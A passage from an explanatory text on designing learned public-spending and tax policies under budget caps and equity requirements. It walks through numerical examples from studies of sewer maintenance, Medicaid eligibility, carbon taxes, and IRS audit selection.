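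Timing is also a difficulty, because the simulated planner pays the transfer at the end of the year, when the revenue is known. Real households need the money monthly, so a government has to pay from a forecast and correct the error later.

### Cutting a plan to fit a cap

A learned policy may also propose specific amounts that add up to more than the budget cap. If it proposes transfers of 80 and 40 to two households and the cap is 100, a repair rule has to cut 20 from the total before anyone is paid.

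Proportional scaling multiplies both amounts by 100/120. The households receive 66.7 and 33.3, and each loses 16.7%.

Euclidean projection instead looks for the affordable plan closest to the proposal $y$, measured by squared differences:

$$\min_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\le 100$$

The solution subtracts the same amount $\theta$ from every transfer, stopping at zero, so $x_i=\max(0,\,y_i-\theta)$, with $\theta$ just large enough to meet the cap. Here $\theta=10$, which cuts the larger household transfer from 80 to 70 (12.5%) and the smaller from 40 to 30 (25%).

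The difference is starker for small payments. If a third household were due 5, the plan would total 125. Under scaling, the three households would receive 64, 32 and 4, while under projection they would receive 70, 30 and nothing.

The choice of repair rule is therefore a choice about distribution, because a cap on the total does not determine who should lose. If the transfer of 80 goes to a family with no other income, projection protects the family that needs the money most. If it goes to someone with high past earnings, as in some unemployment schemes, projection protects the better-off household. Who bears the cut also depends on how the programmer measures distance, since dividing each squared difference by $y_i$ makes proportional scaling the nearest plan.

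Like action masks, the repair rule should be applied in training as well as in use, so that the policy does not learn spending plans that depend on money it will not get.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

To enforce a limit on total spending, a programmer can add the remaining budget $\delta_t$ to the state, as Lu and Yi do, subtract each cost as it arises, and exclude any action that costs more than what is left:

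$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-c(s_t,a_t),\qquad a_t\ \text{allowed only if}\ c(s_t,a_t)\le\delta_t$$

The policy can then learn to save early in the year for a later flood season. This works for one-off grants, where the agency knows the cost when it decides. But many public decisions create later costs. An agency that admits a patient to a treatment programme may have to pay for the treatment for years.

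In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) extend the budget test to costs that follow an action. They estimate $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected total cost that any policy could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including the cost of $a$ itself. They allow an action only if this estimate is within the remaining budget.

Subtracting each cost from the remaining budget is enough to prevent overspending when outcomes are certain, but it can fail when they are random. Suppose a fund has 10 million left and considers a scheme that costs 4 million now and, with equal probability, either 2 or 8 million later. The expected total is 9 million, so a test based on expected cost allows the scheme. If the later cost turns out to be 8 million, the fund has only 6 million to pay it, and no permitted action remains.

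Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the exact balance with an adjusted one. Leaving out discounting, their update is

$$\delta_{t+1}=V_C^*(s_{t+1})+\delta_t-Q_C^*(s_t,a_t)$$

where $V_C^*(s_{t+1})$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state onwards. In the example, the fund's allowance becomes 8 + 10 − 9 = 9 million after the bad outcome and 2 + 10 − 9 = 3 million after the good one. The average is 6 million, exactly what the fund has left, so it keeps to its 10 million on average. After the bad outcome, though, its total spending can reach 13 million.

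This is enough for an insurer with many similar funds, but not for an agency that must never exceed its appropriation and so has to reserve money for the worst case. The scheme could cost 12 million in total, so the agency would have to refuse it, just as a shield would block it.

The adjusted rule can also exclude some policies that would have met the average limit. In a small grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could calculate the best policy exactly, the resulting loss was small and shrank as outcomes became more predictable. They also trained policies from fixed datasets on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. Average costs in the three groups of tasks were 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. Staying well below the limit is reassuring when a robot must avoid collisions, but a welfare agency would have to justify leaving a third of its budget unspent.

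### A five-year sewer budget

Public works often face both an annual cap and a multi-year total. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) tests a method for this on sewer data from an Ontario municipality. Each year, the planner decides which sewersheds (areas that drain into the same sewers) to flush. It can spend \$500,000 over five years and must spend between \$95,000 and \$105,000 each year. Flushing costs \$3 a metre and returns a sewer to prime condition. The largest sewershed costs \$103,930 to flush, just under the annual cap.

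Fard and Yuan use one neural network to propose the year's budget and another to give each sewershed a priority. A conventional optimiser then picks the set of sewersheds that gives the greatest priority-weighted improvement within the year's budget. This step is a kind of projection, since it turns any set of priorities into a plan that fits the budget.

To protect the five-year total, the year's budget must leave enough for the minimum spending in later years:

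$$b_t=\min\Big(\text{proposed budget},\;\; B-\sum_{k<t}b_k-\sum_{k>t}b^{\min}_k\Big)$$

Fard and Yuan's paper prints the maximum of two amounts here, but only the minimum keeps spending within the total budget. If the planner has \$500,000 for five years and spends \$105,000 in each of the first two, it can spend at most \$100,000 in the third, because it has to keep \$95,000 for each of the last two.

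The baseline was deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each available action. Its actions were the combinations of sewersheds that fit the annual limits, so it too could choose only affordable options. Condition is scored from 1 (pristine) to 5 (failed).

| Sewersheds | Affordable combinations per year | Average condition, Q-learning | Average condition, two-level method |
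|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.4744 | 1.4723 |
| 15 | 364 | 1.6629 | 1.5368 |
| 20 | 7,448 | 1.8128 | 1.5375 |

The two-level method scales better to larger networks because each new sewershed adds only one priority, while the number of combinations grows very rapidly. With 20 sewersheds, the method's average condition score was about 15% lower.

On the smallest network, an exhaustive search found the best possible plan, which had a condition of 1.4687 and cost \$498,925. Q-learning found that plan in 9 of 100 training runs. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters good plans, found it in 11. The two-level method never found it, but 86 of its runs ended with the same near-optimal plan, which scored 1.4691 and cost \$3,361 less, a difference a city would hardly notice. The genetic algorithm had a slightly better average, 1.4716, and Fard and Yuan give no results for it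 on the larger networks, so it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning is better than older methods.

### Allocating a fixed budget once

Many programmes make a single round of decisions, such as whom to admit to a training course. The problem is then simpler and doesn't need reinforcement learning. Let $v_i$ be the benefit of treating person $i$, $w_i$ the cost, $W$ the budget, and $d_i$ equal to 1 if the person is treated and 0 otherwise:

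$$\max_d\;\sum_i v_i d_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i d_i\le W$$

Put a price $\lambda$ on each unit of money and subtract the cost of the programme from its benefit. The objective becomes

$$\sum_i (v_i-\lambda w_i)\,d_i+\lambda W$$

Each person now appears in a separate term, so the best choice is to treat everyone for whom $v_i-\lambda w_i$ is positive, meaning those whose benefit per unit of cost, $v_i/w_i$, exceeds $\lambda$. The price $\lambda$ is set so that the programme just uses up the budget. In practice, an agency ranks people by benefit per unit of cost and treats them in that order until the money runs out. This price is the budget's multiplier, or shadow price, and is roughly the benefit that one more unit of money would bring.

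Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, gives an example with six people and a budget of 12.

| Person | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |

With a budget of 12, an agency that treated the person with the largest benefit first would spend 10 on person 1 and the remaining 2 on person 5, for a total benefit of 28. If it instead ranked people by benefit per unit of cost, it would treat persons 5, 3, 6 and 4, spending the full 12 for a total benefit of 42.

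Ranking can go wrong when the next person on the list costs more than the money left. Suppose the budget is 10, one person costs 6 and gains 7, and two others each cost 5 and gain 5. If the first person is ranked highest and funded, the remaining 4 is too little for either of the others, so the total benefit is 7, whereas funding the other two would give 10. This hardly matters in a large programme, because it happens only when the budget is nearly spent.

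Better targeting can achieve considerably more with the same budget. Bhattacharya and Dupas (2012), in *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment Under Budget Constraints*, used data from a randomised experiment with subsidies for anti-malaria bed nets in western Kenya. Allocating the subsidies by wealth, presence of children and possession of a bank account increased subsidy use by about 9 percentage points compared with allocation by wealth alone, and by 17 points compared with random allocation.

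### Adding a minimum number of people

Cerulli's main contribution is to add a coverage requirement, which says that the programme must reach at least a given share of the population. Governments impose such minimums for fairness or political support. The rule then becomes to treat person $i$ if

$$v_i+\nu\ge\lambda w_i$$

where $\nu$ is the multiplier on coverage. It acts as a bonus for each person treated, and it is zero if the programme would have reached enough people anyway.

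Adding the same bonus to everyone's benefit changes the ranking, because it raises the score per unit of cost more for people who cost less to treat. Suppose the budget is 12 and four people apply. Ana would gain 20 at a cost of 8, Ben would gain 9 at a cost of 4, and Cem and Dia would each gain 4 at a cost of 4. With no minimum number of people to treat, the agency treats Ana and Ben for a total benefit of 29. If it must treat three people, it can afford only Ben, Cem and Dia. This excludes Ana, who has the highest benefit per unit of cost, and lowers the total benefit to 17. A bonus of 16 leads to the same choice, since it raises the scores per unit of cost to 6.25 for Ben and 5 for Cem and Dia, but only to 4.5 for Ana.

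Simple ranking by $v_i/w_i$ does not account for this effect. In Cerulli's simulations with 500 people, its decisions differed from those of the optimal rule for 15.2% of people when costs varied and the minimum coverage requirement was binding. If either condition was absent, the figure was 0.2% or less. Cerulli also tested an algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ step by step while enforcing the minimum. It lost about 2% of the achievable benefit with 50 people and less than 1% with 500. An agency can therefore keep the simple list unless its minimum is binding and its costs per person are very unequal.

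### Why data can't guarantee both the budget and the best result

All the methods so far assume the agency knows its costs. If a contractor raised the price of flushing sewers by 10%, the best plan in the Ontario example would cost \$548,818, far above the limit. Social programmes are harder to cost than sewers, because some eligible people never apply and others need much more than the average.

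*Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2024) studies how a government can choose a policy when it has to estimate benefits and costs from an experiment. It shows that no method can guarantee, across a wide range of possible populations, that with enough data the chosen policy will almost certainly both keep its true cost within the budget and achieve at least nearly the benefit of the best affordable policy.

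Suppose the budget is 100 per head. In region A, an income limit of 30,000 costs exactly 100 and produces a benefit of 10, while the best cheaper rule produces only 8. In region B, the same limit costs 100.50. A survey that measures costs to within about 2 cannot distinguish the regions. A method that chooses this limit in A will usually choose it in B as well and exceed the budget there. If it avoids the limit to stay within budget in B, it loses a fifth of the benefit in A. A larger survey would distinguish these two regions, but not A from another region where the limit costs 100.05.

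The argument depends on the drop from 10 to 8. If benefits fell gradually as spending fell, a slightly cheaper rule would give up little benefit and the conflict would mostly disappear. Sun argues that sudden drops are realistic because some expansions bring benefits at no net cost, for instance when healthier or better-paid people pay more tax. Sun cites Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, who estimated that 14 of 133 welfare programmes had a net cost of zero or less.

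In the theorem, even an overspend of one cent also counts as a failure. Large overspends become less likely as the sample grows, even if the government simply trusts its estimates. The result is therefore most troubling where the law allows no overspend at all.

### Three rules tested on Medicaid

Sun compares three ways of choosing a policy $g$, given its estimated benefit $\hat W(g)$, its estimated cost $\hat B(g)$ and the budget $k$.

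The plug-in rule treats the estimates as exact and picks the best policy with $\hat B(g)\le k$. The safety-margin rule requires the estimated cost to be lower than the budget by a multiple of its standard error:

$$\hat B(g)+m\cdot\text{se}(g)\le k$$

The trade-off rule has no firm limit. It charges a price $\bar\lambda$ for each unit of overspending and maximises

$$\hat W(g)-\bar\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\hat B(g)-k\big)$$

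Sun applied them to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon had allocated eligibility by lottery, so people who won can be compared fairly with those who did not. The state's current income limit is 138% of the federal poverty level for every household. Sun asked whether limits that vary with the number of children could improve health without costing more per enrollee.

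The data covered 10,135 people. Eligibility raised the share who reported good health by 3.1 percentage points among adults without children, 10.3 among those with one child and 1.5 among those with two or more. The costs were uncertain; for people with one child, the estimated cost was \$348 above the current level, with a standard error of \$247.

Sun then treated this sample as the whole population, drew 500 new samples from it and applied each rule to every new sample. Because she knew the true costs in that population, she could count how often each rule exceeded the budget.

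| Rule | Samples in which the policy broke the budget | Benefit compared with the best affordable policy | Average cost relative to the budget, per enrollee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 35.4% | 6% lower | \$3 below |
| Safety margin | 8% | 60% lower | \$57 below |
| Trade-off | 79.6% | 2% higher | \$105 above |

The safety margin prevented most of the overspending but lost more than half of the health gain. Sun designed it to fail in at most 5% of samples, but it failed in 8% because that guarantee holds only for very large samples. A finance ministry would not accept the plug-in rule's one-in-three chance of overspending, even though the rule looks good on average.

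The high cost is partly due to the size of the margin. In an earlier version of the paper, Sun (2021) estimated the multiple $m$ at 2.56. The multiple has to be this large because it protects against errors in all the candidate policies at once, and the optimiser tends to pick policies whose costs the sample understates. For a policy that covers everybody, the standard error was \$97, so the estimated cost would have to be about \$248 below the budget. Four times as much data would halve this margin.

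For the trade-off rule, Sun valued a move from poor or fair health to good health at \$60,000, so the rule exceeds the budget only when the extra money buys at least one such improvement for every \$60,000. On the original sample, it raised the income limits for families with children and went over budget by an estimated \$110 per enrollee. The safety-margin rule, in the 2021 version, chose a policy estimated to cost \$140 less than the budget allowed. Sun recommends the safety margin for financially conservative governments and the trade-off for those that want to reach as many people as possible. A government can use the trade-off rule only if it can legally borrow the difference.

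### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes (the Lucas critique). A policy can therefore meet its budget in every simulation and still miss it in the real economy.

Suppose people earn 1,000 in total and pay tax at 20%, which raises 200. A planner that treats incomes as fixed expects a rate of 30% to raise 300. But people now keep 70% of what they earn instead of 80%, and some will work less or report less. If $e$ is the elasticity of income, revenue will be

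$$0.3\times 1000\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^{e}$$

Revenue comes to 267 with an elasticity of 0.87, the regression estimate, but only 201 with an elasticity of 3, the value that performed best in the AI Economist experiment. A government that relied on the regression estimate and spent 267 would be 66 short if the higher elasticity were correct.

Simulations with learning agents partly address the Lucas critique, because the agents adjust when the tax changes. But if the agents cannot emigrate or hide income, as in the AI Economist, the simulator will overstate the revenue from any tax that would lead real people to do either.

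The cost of a spending rule also depends on how people respond to it. In Sun's simulated population, the best affordable policy set the income limit at 75% of the poverty level for adults without children and 343% for those with one child. The experiment assigned eligibility by lottery, so it measured how eligibility affected people's health and use of care, but not how many people would reduce their earnings to stay below a new limit. If a programme costs 5,000 per person and is meant for 1,000 people, 50 more who cut their earnings to qualify would add 250,000 to the planned cost of 5 million.

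A statistical safety margin does not protect against changes in how people respond to a new tax rate. It covers the error from observing a sample instead of the whole population, so it shrinks as the sample grows. A million records from the old tax system would make the margin tiny but provide little evidence about the effects of an untried rate.

### Planning for the worst case

A government can instead require the budget to hold under every response it considers plausible. In the tax example, it would plan to spend 201, the revenue at an elasticity of 3. If the elasticity turns out to be 0.87, it will have left 66 unspent, a quarter of what it could have spent. The guarantee also covers only the responses the government considered.

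A reserve holds back less spending if the government can release it during the year. Tax receipts arrive every month, so by summer the treasury has a better idea which elasticity was right. A policy whose state includes the remaining budget can respond, for example by approving road repairs in the autumn that it postponed in the spring. Postponement works poorly for health insurance, because a family turned away in January can't get back the months it spent without cover.

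## Equity requirements: floors, gaps and guarantees that nobody loses

The AI Economist's planner can trade equality for output. A government that wants to protect equality more firmly can limit how a policy distributes gains and burdens. It then has to decide whose outcomes count and what to compare them with, and these choices lead to different policies.

### Five forms of equity requirement

In the formulas below, $u_i(\pi)$ is the outcome of person $i$ under policy $\pi$, such as income after tax, and $u_g(\pi)$ is the average outcome of group $g$. The baseline $\pi_0$ is usually the current policy. Income groups are numbered from poorest to richest, and $b_k(\pi)$ is the average burden on group $k$.

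| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | $u_g(\pi)\ge m$ for every $g$ | No group's average falls below $m$ |
| Maximum gap | $\lvert u_g(\pi)-u_h(\pi)\rvert\le\epsilon$ for every pair $g,h$ | No two groups are more than $\epsilon$ apart |
| Cap on the Gini index | $\text{Gini}(\pi)\le\kappa$ | Inequality across the whole population stays at or below $\kappa$ |
| Burdens that do not fall as income rises | $b_1(\pi)\le b_2(\pi)\le\dots\le b_K(\pi)$ | Richer groups bear at least as much as poorer ones |
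| Nobody worse off | $u_i(\pi)\ge u_i(\pi_0)$ for every $i$ | Everyone does at least as well as under the baseline |

Suppose low earners and high earners each make up half the population. Under the current policy, their average incomes are 20 and 60, and a planner can choose among six new policies. All incomes are in thousands, after taxes and transfers. The Gini index is calculated as if everyone in a group had the group's average income.

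| Policy | Low earners | High earners | Sum | Gini | Tax rate, low / high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 90 | 108 | 0.33 | 15% / 10% |
| B | 19 | 85 | 104 | 0.32 | 12% / 12% |
| C | 21 | 80 | 101 | 0.29 | 10% / 14% |
| D | 25 | 70 | 95 | 0.24 | 5% / 20% |
| E | 28 | 60 | 88 | 0.18 | 0% / 28% |
| F | 32 | 48 | 80 | 0.10 | 0% / 40% |

A planner that maximises the sum picks A. If tax rates must not fall as income rises, it picks B. If neither group may lose compared with today, it picks C, because A and B leave low earners below their current income of 20. A floor of 25 leads to D, a Gini cap of 0.2 to E and a maximum gap of 20 to F. Low earners' income ranges from 19 to 32 depending on which of these five fairness requirements the government chooses.

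Growth also affects the requirements differently. If every income doubles, the gap between the groups doubles, the Gini index stays the same, and a fixed floor becomes easier to meet. The guarantee that nobody loses depends heavily on the baseline. If low earners' income had dropped to 18 before the reform, policy A would satisfy the guarantee.

A floor is the easiest of these to add to a CMDP, which limits sums of costs. To set a floor of $m$, the programmer counts the group's income as a negative cost and sets the limit at $-m$. The Gini index is a ratio that depends on everyone's income at once, so an algorithm cannot simply add it up step by step.

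### A carbon tax from which no generation loses

It is hard to guarantee that nobody loses from climate policy, because people pay a carbon tax now and much of the benefit goes to people not yet born. Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*, searched for a tax that would leave every generation at least as well off as it would be without climate policy. Economists call such a reform Pareto-improving.

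The simulated economy contains 12 generations at any time. Each period lasts five years, and people enter at age 20, retire at 60 and leave at 80. Production emits carbon dioxide, and warming reduces output. The amount of carbon emitted per unit of production is random, and so is the temperature at which the climate passes a tipping point and damage rises sharply. Without a carbon tax, warming averages about 3°C after 150 years. Damage then averages 4% of output but exceeds 15% in the worst runs.

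The tax rate is a straight-line function of total past emissions $E_t$, measured in thousands of gigatonnes of carbon:

$$\tau_t=\vartheta_0+\vartheta_E E_t$$

Each period, the government pays all the revenue to the households alive at the time, with a fixed share for each of the 12 age groups. The budget therefore balances by construction, as in the AI Economist. The planner gives equal weight to 40 generations, from the oldest alive at the start to those born over the next 150 years. The equity constraint is

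$$\mathbb{E}_0[\tilde U_t(\vartheta)]\ge \mathbb{E}_0[U_t]\quad\text{for each of the 40 generations } t$$

where $\tilde U_t$ is a generation's lifetime utility with the tax, $U_t$ is its utility without the tax, and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over all possible futures, as seen from the start.

Testing one tax rule takes 10,000 simulated futures, and an optimiser may need to try thousands of rules. Kübler and colleagues avoided most of this work by training surrogates, which are fast approximations of a slow model. They first trained a neural network to predict how much households would save under any tax rule in a given range. The network took the tax parameters as inputs, so one training run covered all the rules. Training reduced the errors in the equations that describe households' best choices.

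They then used this network to simulate about 500 tax rules, choosing the last 50 or so where a new simulation would be most informative. They fitted Gaussian processes, a statistical method for interpolating smoothly between known points, to the results. For the constrained problem, they fitted one per generation so that a conventional optimiser could get estimates of welfare for all 40 generations almost instantly, and the final search took about a second.

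Kübler and colleagues call the selection of those extra simulations "a form of reinforcement learning", but the whole study is better described as machine learning for policy search. Rawat describes reinforcement learning as estimating values from sampled experience. In this study, the network learned to satisfy the equations of a known model, and the optimiser chose a few numbers. The result is still a learned policy because it sets the tax rate from observed emissions.

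| | Tax on past emissions, preset transfers, no guarantee | Tax on past emissions, chosen transfers, guarantee | More complex tax, chosen transfers, guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in social welfare | 1.6% | 0.42% | 0.45% |
| Early generations | Lose up to 5% | Stay close to the baseline | Stay close to the baseline |
| Last generations | Gain about 4.8% | Gain nearly 1.4% | Gain just over 1.4% |
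| Average warming after 150 years | About 2.7°C | Just under 3°C | Just under 3°C |

A welfare gain of 1.6% is worth as much as consuming 1.6% more throughout life. The more complex tax also depends on the current carbon intensity of production and on how close the climate is to its tipping point, but it adds little to the gain. This suggests that a rule short enough to print in a statute can achieve nearly all of the available gain.

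The guarantee makes the tax much lower. Without it, the chosen parameters ($\vartheta_0=-0.01$ and $\vartheta_E=0.43$) give a rate of about 36% at the start, when $E_t$ is 0.851, and 68% once $E_t$ reaches 1.6. With the guarantee, the parameters are −0.186 and 0.225, and the rate rises from 0.5% to 17% over the same range. The main climate benefit is then protection against the worst outcomes, with the damage exceeded in only 1% of runs falling from about 9% of output to 7%.

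The guarantee reduces the welfare gain by at least 1.2 percentage points in this model. The gain fell from 1.6% to 0.42%, but the first run used preset transfers that favoured the young, while the optimiser set the transfers in the second. Optimising the transfers in the first run too would have produced a gain of at least 1.6%, because the preset shares would still have been an option. The guarantee reduces the gain partly because the government cannot borrow. Later generations gain the most, but the government has no way to use their gains to compensate earlier ones.

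The constraint that nobody loses holds only on average over possible futures, so a generation can still lose in some of them. The model also treats all members of a generation as identical, so it does not distinguish a coal miner from a teacher of the same age. The optimised transfers would be awkward to defend as well. Under the simpler tax, people aged 55 to 59 receive 14.3% of the revenue and those aged 50 to 54 receive 6.6%. Under the more complex one, people aged 70 to 74 receive nothing.

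### Tax audits and income

A tax audit takes time, causes worry, and can freeze a refund that a poor household needs for rent. Governments may therefore care how audits are distributed across incomes, even if every audit is lawful. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, studied this distribution with the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Vertical equity means treating people in different circumstances in appropriately different ways, whereas horizontal equity means treating similar people alike.

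In 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly \$1 million. Yet about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 showed that richer taxpayers were more likely to understate their tax by over \$200. Random selection matters because ordinary audits cover only the people the IRS chose to audit.

Black and colleagues trained models on the random audits and used each one to select the top 0.644% of returns, about 1.1 million a year. Most models predicted the probability that a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than \$200. The researchers divided taxpayers into ten income groups and tested four equity constraints on random forests, which average many decision trees.

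Equal audit rates require the same chance of an audit in every income group. Equal true positive rates require this only among taxpayers who understated their tax. Equalised odds require it among taxpayers who understated their tax and, separately, among those who did not. The last constraint, monotonicity, requires that audit rates not fall as income rises.

| What the model predicts | Equity constraint | Revenue (billion) | Audits that found no significant error | Cost to the IRS (billion) |
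|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an understatement | None | \$3.05 | 3.5% | \$0.08 |
| Probability of an understatement | Equal audit rates | \$2.75 | 8.0% | \$0.07 |
| Probability of an understatement | Equal true positive rates | \$0.69 | 12.4% | \$0.15 |
| Probability of an understatement | Equalised odds | \$0.53 | 13.6% | \$0.15 |
| Probability of an understatement | Monotonicity | \$3.00 | 4.0% | \$0.10 |
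| Amount understated | None | \$10.22 | 23.3% | \$0.50 |

Monotonicity cost only \$50 million, partly because the optimiser found the least expensive way to comply. It audited every income group from the fourth upwards at the same rate, which satisfies the formula without auditing the rich more often than the middle.

The other three constraints cost more and did not fully work. The researchers imposed them while training the model, before the audit budget limited how many taxpayers could be selected. Balanced predictions can still produce an unbalanced audit list when the IRS can audit only the top 0.644%, and the run meant to equalise audit rates failed to do so. For monotonicity, by contrast, Black and colleagues used a linear program that constrained the audit list itself. The large losses from equalised odds may therefore be partly due to how the researchers imposed it. An agency should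 apply an equity constraint to its final decisions, because those are what people experience.

The biggest change came from predicting how much tax was understated instead of whether it was understated. The model that predicted the amount raised more than three times as much revenue, and its audit rates rose with income almost everywhere without any constraint. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of having understated their tax by \$500, and another has a 30% chance of having understated it by \$20,000. The model that predicts whether tax was understated audits the first taxpayer, for an expected \$450, while the model that predicts the amount audits the second, for an expected \$6,000. But nearly a quarter of the latter model's audits found no significant error, so it audited many more compliant people.

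It also cost the IRS six times as much, and the result reverses when the budget is fixed in dollars. The IRS does many audits of low earners by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission. Audits in the top income group can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. If the two audits above cost \$20 and \$820, the smaller one returns \$22.50 per dollar spent and the larger \$7.30. The previous section maximised the benefit of a fixed budget by ranking cases by return per dollar. Here, that method put almost all audits on low earners, whichever model made the predictions.

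With \$125 million to spend, the model that predicted amounts raised \$21.1 billion under this ranking, but only \$2.2 billion when the ranking ignored costs. An agency short of money therefore has a strong reason to audit the poor, and a monotonicity requirement would cost it far more than \$50 million. Black and colleagues note that auditing one group by mail and the other in person is itself a policy choice. They also left out deterrence and the cost of audits to taxpayers, so their work does not establish that monotonicity is the right standard.

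### Tax audits and race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so its selection methods cannot use it. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) inferred race from names and neighbourhoods across about 148 million tax returns. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, they estimated that the IRS nevertheless audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

Much of the disparity arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit in this group, keeping the number of audits the same. They changed only what the model predicted and imposed no constraint on race.

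| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total understatement of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

A model trained to find overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the real disparity, while one trained to find all unpaid tax reversed it. The claimants who understate their tax the most typically have business income and report so little of it that they appear poor, and few of them are Black. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. These errors are more common among Black claimants, probably in part because the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

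Prediction errors add to the disparity. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, the audit rates would be 2.31% and 1.23%, a smaller difference than the model produced. One possible reason is that birth certificates, which the IRS uses to check claims, are more likely to lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The change of target would not reduce revenue. The average audit would uncover \$10,164 instead of \$5,952. But auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about \$370, compared with \$23 for other claimants, and these more expensive audits would rise from 3% to 93% of the total. The extra tax far exceeds the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed staff would have to do fewer audits at first.

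But a better target does not guarantee equal treatment. The gap between the two groups is 1.75 percentage points under the first model and 1.26 points in the other direction under the second. A maximum gap of one point would rule out both. To enforce such a limit, the IRS would have to record or estimate race, which it does not do now.

### When a limit on differences makes both groups worse off

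Suppose a planner has two options. One gives low earners 30 and high earners 45, and the other gives them 32 and 60. If the gap can be at most 20, the planner has to choose the first, although both groups would prefer the second. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that tightening the parity constraints common in machine learning can also reduce the welfare of both groups.

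Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that such results are close to unavoidable for a family of popular fairness definitions. Their example is a college that wants both more graduates and more students from an under-represented group. One of these definitions, counterfactual fairness, requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if their race had been different, even where that would have changed their schooling and test score.

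In the example, this requirement forces the college to admit by lottery, with the same chance for every applicant, because a different race could have led to any test score. The highest chance of admission that any applicant has must equal the average of the chances this person would have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if all of those chances are equally high. The same argument then applies to everyone else.

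In a simplified version, 300 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y compete for 100 places. Test scores show that 150 applicants from group X and 30 from group Y are well prepared. Well-prepared students graduate 90% of the time and the others 30% of the time. On average, a lottery admits 25 students from group Y and produces 57 graduates. If the college instead admits all 30 well-prepared applicants from group Y and 70 of the well-prepared applicants from group X, it gets 90 graduates and a more diverse class.

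A milder definition, counterfactual equalised odds, requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The most efficient policies admit everyone above a cut-off, which can differ between groups. The number of places and the first requirement already determine both cut-offs, so the second requirement can hold only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, for almost every possible population, any policy that meets this definition has an alternative with the same number of places that every decision-maker they consider would prefer. They extended the result to ordinary equalised odds, the most expensive constraint in the audit study.

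Here, "every decision-maker" means people who agree on which applicants within each group are the most promising and differ only in how much they value diversity. The theorem does not cover every applicant. In the simplified example, group X loses five places, and its less prepared applicants could reasonably prefer the lottery, which gave them a chance they now lose.

The objection is also limited to equity requirements that compare groups with one another, such as maximum gaps and equal rates. These can rule out a policy because it makes one group much better off. If a policy meets a floor, any policy that gives every group more meets it too. A floor will therefore never lead a planner whose objective rises with each group's outcome to choose a policy when another available policy would give every group more. The same is true of a guarantee against losses.

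*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) offers a way to keep using such comparisons. The planner first discards every policy that another policy beats for all groups, then picks the fairest of the rest. In the two-option example, this removes the option with 30 and 45 before the planner compares gaps.

### Putting a price on unequal outcomes

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) proposes dropping fairness constraints and instead asking the people responsible how much they value different outcomes. A program then finds the policy with the highest total value within the budget. The paper's example is free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, who risk arrest and jail if they miss a court date.

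The cheapest way to raise attendance is to offer rides where they have the largest effect per dollar, which favours people who live near the court. Vietnamese clients tend to live further away. With a budget of about \$80,000, this approach would spend \$7.40 per white client and \$5.38 per Vietnamese client. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore charge a price for unequal spending:

$$U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\sum_g \lambda_g\,\lvert \bar c_g(\pi)-\bar c(\pi)\rvert$$

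Here $r$ is the value of rides and court appearances, $\bar c_g$ is spending per person in group $g$, $\bar c$ is spending per person overall, and $\lambda_g$ sets the penalty for a difference between $\bar c_g$ and $\bar c$.

If these were the only two groups and had equal numbers, each would be \$1.01 from the average. Suppose this plan raises attendance by 4.0 percentage points, and a plan with equal spending raises it by 3.7. With a penalty of 0.1 points for each dollar a group is from the average, the unequal plan scores about 3.8, above the equal plan's 3.7. With a penalty of 0.2, it scores about 3.6, below the equal plan. To set the penalty, the officials have to state how much attendance they would give up for equal spending, which they don't have to do when they set a fixed limit on the gap.

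Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also warn against trying to make an algorithm fair by restricting its inputs. For example, risk scores that leave out gender overestimate women's risk of reoffending, which may lead courts to detain more women.

### Welfare weights or a stated floor

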